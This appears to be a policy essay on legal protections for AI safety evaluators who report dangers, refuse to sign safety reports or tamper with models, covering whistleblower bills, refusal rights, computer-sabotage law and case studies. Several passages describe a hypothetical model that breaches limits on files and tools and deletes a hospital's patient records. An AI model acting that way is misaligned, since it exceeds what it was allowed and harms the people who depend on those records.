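*Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the whistleblower bill's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect whistleblowers.

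In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent before Congress left for its recess, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Any single senator can block a bill under this procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in connection with another bill. So although Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, that is weak evidence of how a vote would go. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

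### The new AI safety bills

The federal AI safety bills of 2026 would mostly regulate companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes proposals for audits, mandatory shutdown methods, standards for tracking AI agents and a permanent ban on superintelligence, but no protection for employees. Some could still help whistleblowers indirectly. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other members of the House, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk". An insider could then report such a risk to an official with the power to act on it.

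A Senate proposal could have the opposite effect. In September John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would require AI companies to show they take reasonable care to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that part of the bill would stop states from enforcing some of their own laws on AI risks. But President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

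In a joint letter against blocking state laws, whistleblower groups argued that Grassley's bill "only fulfils its potential if we have meaningful AI laws" (Transparency International U.S., 2025). They are right about reports of violations, since an employee can't report a breach of a law that Congress has suspended. But the bill would also protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, and that protection doesn't depend on any new AI law. Insiders would be worst off if Congress blocked SB 53 and didn't pass Grassley's bill.

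### Refusing dangerous or objectionable work

American workers have a narrow right to refuse work that could kill or seriously injure them. The Supreme Court upheld it in Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980). Two maintenance men at an Ohio factory had refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor, from which a colleague had fallen to his death 12 days earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay and put written reprimands on their records. The Court ruled that an employer may not punish a worker who reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and has no time to get the danger fixed through normal channels. The worker must first ask the employer to fix it, if possible.

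Health and safety law developed around visible dangers to the worker herself, so it fits an AI evaluator's situation badly. She usually works safely at a desk, and the people at risk are strangers. The danger to them may arise weeks after release and affect one customer in thousands. Her colleagues also disagree about the danger, whereas nobody at Whirlpool could doubt that a man could fall through the screen.

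Some laws let workers refuse work to protect the public. A British chef, Mr Masiak, left his job because he would not cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat. In 1999 an appeal tribunal held that the "other persons" whom workers may take steps to protect from serious and imminent danger include members of the public. In the United States, truck drivers may refuse to drive a vehicle if they reasonably fear that its condition will seriously injure themselves or the public, provided they have asked the employer to repair it and the employer has not done so. Nuclear workers there may refuse to take part in practices that break nuclear safety law if they tell the employer why.

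When a truck driver refuses to drive because the brakes are worn, a mechanic can check them in minutes. Congress could give AI evaluators a similar right to refuse, but the law would need a comparable test. It could let evaluators refuse to approve a model until the company has measured how many of its recorded breaches the safeguards catch.

### Refusing together

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that it protected seven men who walked out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore. The act excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors, so it leaves out many senior AI researchers and outside testers.

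The National Labor Relations Act protects action about employees' own working conditions, so a group that acts only for the public may have no protection. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The act didn't protect them because they were worried about the residents and not about their own work. A group of evaluators would therefore do better to object that the company makes them sign reports they don't believe, since that is a condition of their own employment. They could then add the danger to customers.

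The board and courts have generally declined to protect people who stay at work on full pay but refuse particular tasks, which they treat as a partial strike. The conditional pledge, in which 30 engineers would all refuse one task, could therefore go unprotected. A complete walkout over working conditions would be legally safer, even though it would do more damage than refusing one task. But the company could hire permanent replacements, and would then only have to offer the strikers their jobs back as vacancies arose.

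### Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

The best-known American ruling on a researcher who refused work on grounds of conscience went against her. Grace Pierce, a doctor, directed a research section at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In 1975 the company wanted to develop a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, for infants, children and elderly people. By her account, it contained 44 times the concentration of saccharin that regulators allowed in a diet drink. Scientists were then debating whether saccharin caused cancer. The team first agreed that the formula was unsuitable and expected an alternative within about three months. Under pressure from management, the others then agreed to continue. Pierce refused, citing the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, which she regarded as a demotion, and she resigned and sued.

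In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court gave employees a new right not to be dismissed in violation of "a clear mandate of public policy", which judges can find in statutes, regulations, earlier rulings and sometimes professional codes. But Pierce lost, with one judge dissenting. The court saw a difference of medical opinion and found that the oath did not clearly forbid the research. It also pointed out that the company could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed it. The court feared "chaos" if each doctor could decide by conscience whether a project continued.

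The ruling weakens the evaluator's position because she and her manager also disagree about a technical judgement. But part of the court's reasoning supports her. The judges could leave the question to the FDA, whereas AI models don't need approval from any American agency before release. The unilateralist's curse suggests why a single evaluator shouldn't have a permanent veto, but the case for ignoring her is weaker when nobody outside the company will check the model.

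Later law gave people like Pierce some protection. In 1986 New Jersey passed a statute that protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe conflicts with a clear mandate of public policy on health or safety. In California, an inspector named Richard Green complained that his employer was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection, and later lost his job. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that he could sue, because federal aviation safety rules expressed a public policy. His position was much like the evaluator's, but AI has few such rules.

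California also forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in breaking the law. But a state appeals court held in 2019 that an employee who refuses must show that the act would have been illegal, whereas one who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe that one occurred. So an evaluator who only refuses to sign a report takes a bigger legal risk than one who also reports the company to the attorney general, even though refusing alone does the company less harm.

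### Liability for interference

Whistleblower laws barely protect someone who damages a system. Grassley's bill would protect only a "lawful act". The European directive shields people from liability for how they obtained information, unless they committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get it.

Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation can lead to ten years in prison. An employee can commit this crime on a system she is allowed to use. Michael Thomas, an administrator at a Texas software company, deleted more than 600 backup files in 2011 after the company fired his friend. He argued that his job authorised him to delete files. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017, because nobody had authorised him to damage the system. He served about four months in jail and had to pay over $130,000. Davis Lu, a software developer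 in Ohio, wrote code that locked thousands of colleagues out of the company network when his employer disabled his account. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2025.

Both men acted out of a grievance, so a judge might sentence someone who feared for the public more lightly, but that motive would not make the act legal. A defence of necessity usually requires an imminent harm and no lawful alternative, and a secret saboteur will rarely meet those conditions. In Britain, impairing a computer without authority can also bring ten years in prison, or life if it causes serious damage to human welfare.

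Trade-secret law mostly concerns copying and leaking. A company can sue an employee who publishes a training method or model weights, and prosecutors can bring charges in serious cases. US law gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to a newspaper or reports of a danger that breaks no law.

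If an employee interferes, the company can also sue her for breach of contract and for the cost of the damage. If a training run uses 100,000 chips that would each rent for $2 an hour, one lost day is worth $4.8 million, which few employees could pay. If she were dismissed, she would normally also lose any unvested shares.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 29 September 2026 that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report known or suspected sabotage of their models, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security. If the bill passes, an employee who tampered with a model that the military used would have to expect both her employer and the government to investigate.

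An evaluator who openly halts a system in an emergency, such as by suspending one hospital's access when the model is deleting patients' records, takes much less legal risk than one who sabotages it. Written authority from the evaluator's manager would remove most of the remaining risk.

### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what usually happens to whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 items from interviews, news reports and academic work. They give many results as ranges because they could not establish every fact.

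Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%, while the rest saw little or no effect. Half made their first report inside the organisation and half outside it, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside. This is consistent with some employees trying internal channels first and then giving up on them.

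Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample favours famous cases and leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing and people who kept quiet. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, probably in part because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous. This selection could bias the retaliation figure in either direction. A dramatic dismissal can make a case famous, which would push the figure up, but people whom a company silenced completely never appear on the lists, which would push it down. Even if the 30 had been chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

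The organisations in these cases also differ from AI laboratories. The median organisation had more than 38,000 employees, so a whistleblower could often find similar work elsewhere. AI researchers work in a small field where many people know each other, and Beri and Baker expect the social consequences there to be serious. On the other hand, skilled AI researchers can find another job more easily than most people, and Coxon's resignation made him well known but not unemployable. The study suggests that an employee who reports her company should plan for likely retaliation but shouldn't assume that her career is over.

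Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, independent advice and rewards of at least 10–30% of any fine, the share that the US securities regulator pays. At least 87% of the whistleblowers they studied had moral motives, but only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the cases are weak evidence of how well rewards work. Grassley's bill offers no rewards. Even if it did, they would do little for the evaluator, because a danger that breaks no law leads to no fine.

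### The OpenAI dismissal of January 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a planned "adult mode" in ChatGPT that would allow sexual conversations. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sex discrimination, not for her objections, but she denies discriminating against anyone.

The timing fits both accounts. A company that wanted to punish her for objecting to a product would need to give another reason, but a company with a genuine complaint about her would have to act on it even if she had recently objected. To tell which is true, outsiders would need to know when the complaint arrived, who investigated it and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints.

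Her case also shows the limits of SB 53, since sexual content may well harm children but hardly meets the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law could require OpenAI to prove its reasons by clear and convincing evidence, but probably only if she had reported something she reasonably believed was illegal. If she had argued only that the product was unsafe or unwise, OpenAI might never have to prove its account. The lesson for other staff is to put a concern in writing and name any law it involves before a dispute begins.

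### What the evaluator could rely on

In this example, the evaluator works in California, tests models for a company that SB 53 covers, and has reported the six breaches to her manager. Her protection depends on what she does next. The table compares her position with that of a colleague in New York and shows what Grassley's bill would add.

| What she does | California | New York | Grassley's bill |
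|---|---|---|---|
| Warns an official of a danger that breaks no law | Protects her only if the danger is catastrophic | Protects her if she reasonably thinks the danger substantial and specific | Same as New York |
| Reports that the company misled customers about her tests | Protects her if she reasonably thinks this illegal | Same | Protects her if she reasonably thinks it breaks federal law |
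| Refuses to sign the safety report | Protects her only if signing really would break the law | Protects her if she reasonably thinks the release a substantial and specific danger | No clear protection, though it would cover a written warning to her manager |
| Gives the results to a journalist | Little or no protection | Little or no protection | None |
| Tampers with the model | None | None | None |

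She probably counts as safety staff under SB 53, and a model that ignores limits on files and tools might be "evading the control" of its user. But the six breaches don't suggest harm on the scale the act requires. If she writes to the attorney general that the model is catastrophically dangerous, she overstates her evidence and may lose her protection.

Her position is stronger if the company breaks a published promise. Suppose its safety framework requires it to measure its safeguards before release, and it releases the model without measuring them. If it is a large developer, she can report a violation of SB 53 without showing that the breaches could kill anyone. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that reporting a violation counts as a disclosure even if the recipient already knows about it, so the company could not defend itself by arguing that her manager already knew.

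Of the proposed reforms, the federal bill's standard of a substantial and specific danger would help her most, because it would let her report what she knows. If the three colleagues who read her transcripts independently describe how a breach could delete a hospital's records, she has a specific danger, a plausible victim and a measured rate. She would still have to persuade a judge that the danger was substantial, but she wouldn't have to present it as a catastrophe. Covering contractors would do more for outside testers, and larger fines would do more to deter companies, but neither would change whether the law protects her report.

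Congress should also add New York's protection for refusal to the bill, because the company's most immediate demand is for her signature. Neither change would take effect quickly enough to help her within her ten days. She might have to wait 180 days after filing a federal complaint before she could go to court, so the bill would mainly protect her pay and career afterwards, though it might also make her manager hesitate beforehand.

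Until Congress acts, she can improve her position by writing to her manager before the release, describing the specific harm she fears and identifying any part of the safety framework that the release would breach. If the company dismisses her in February, the date on that message may be her best evidence.
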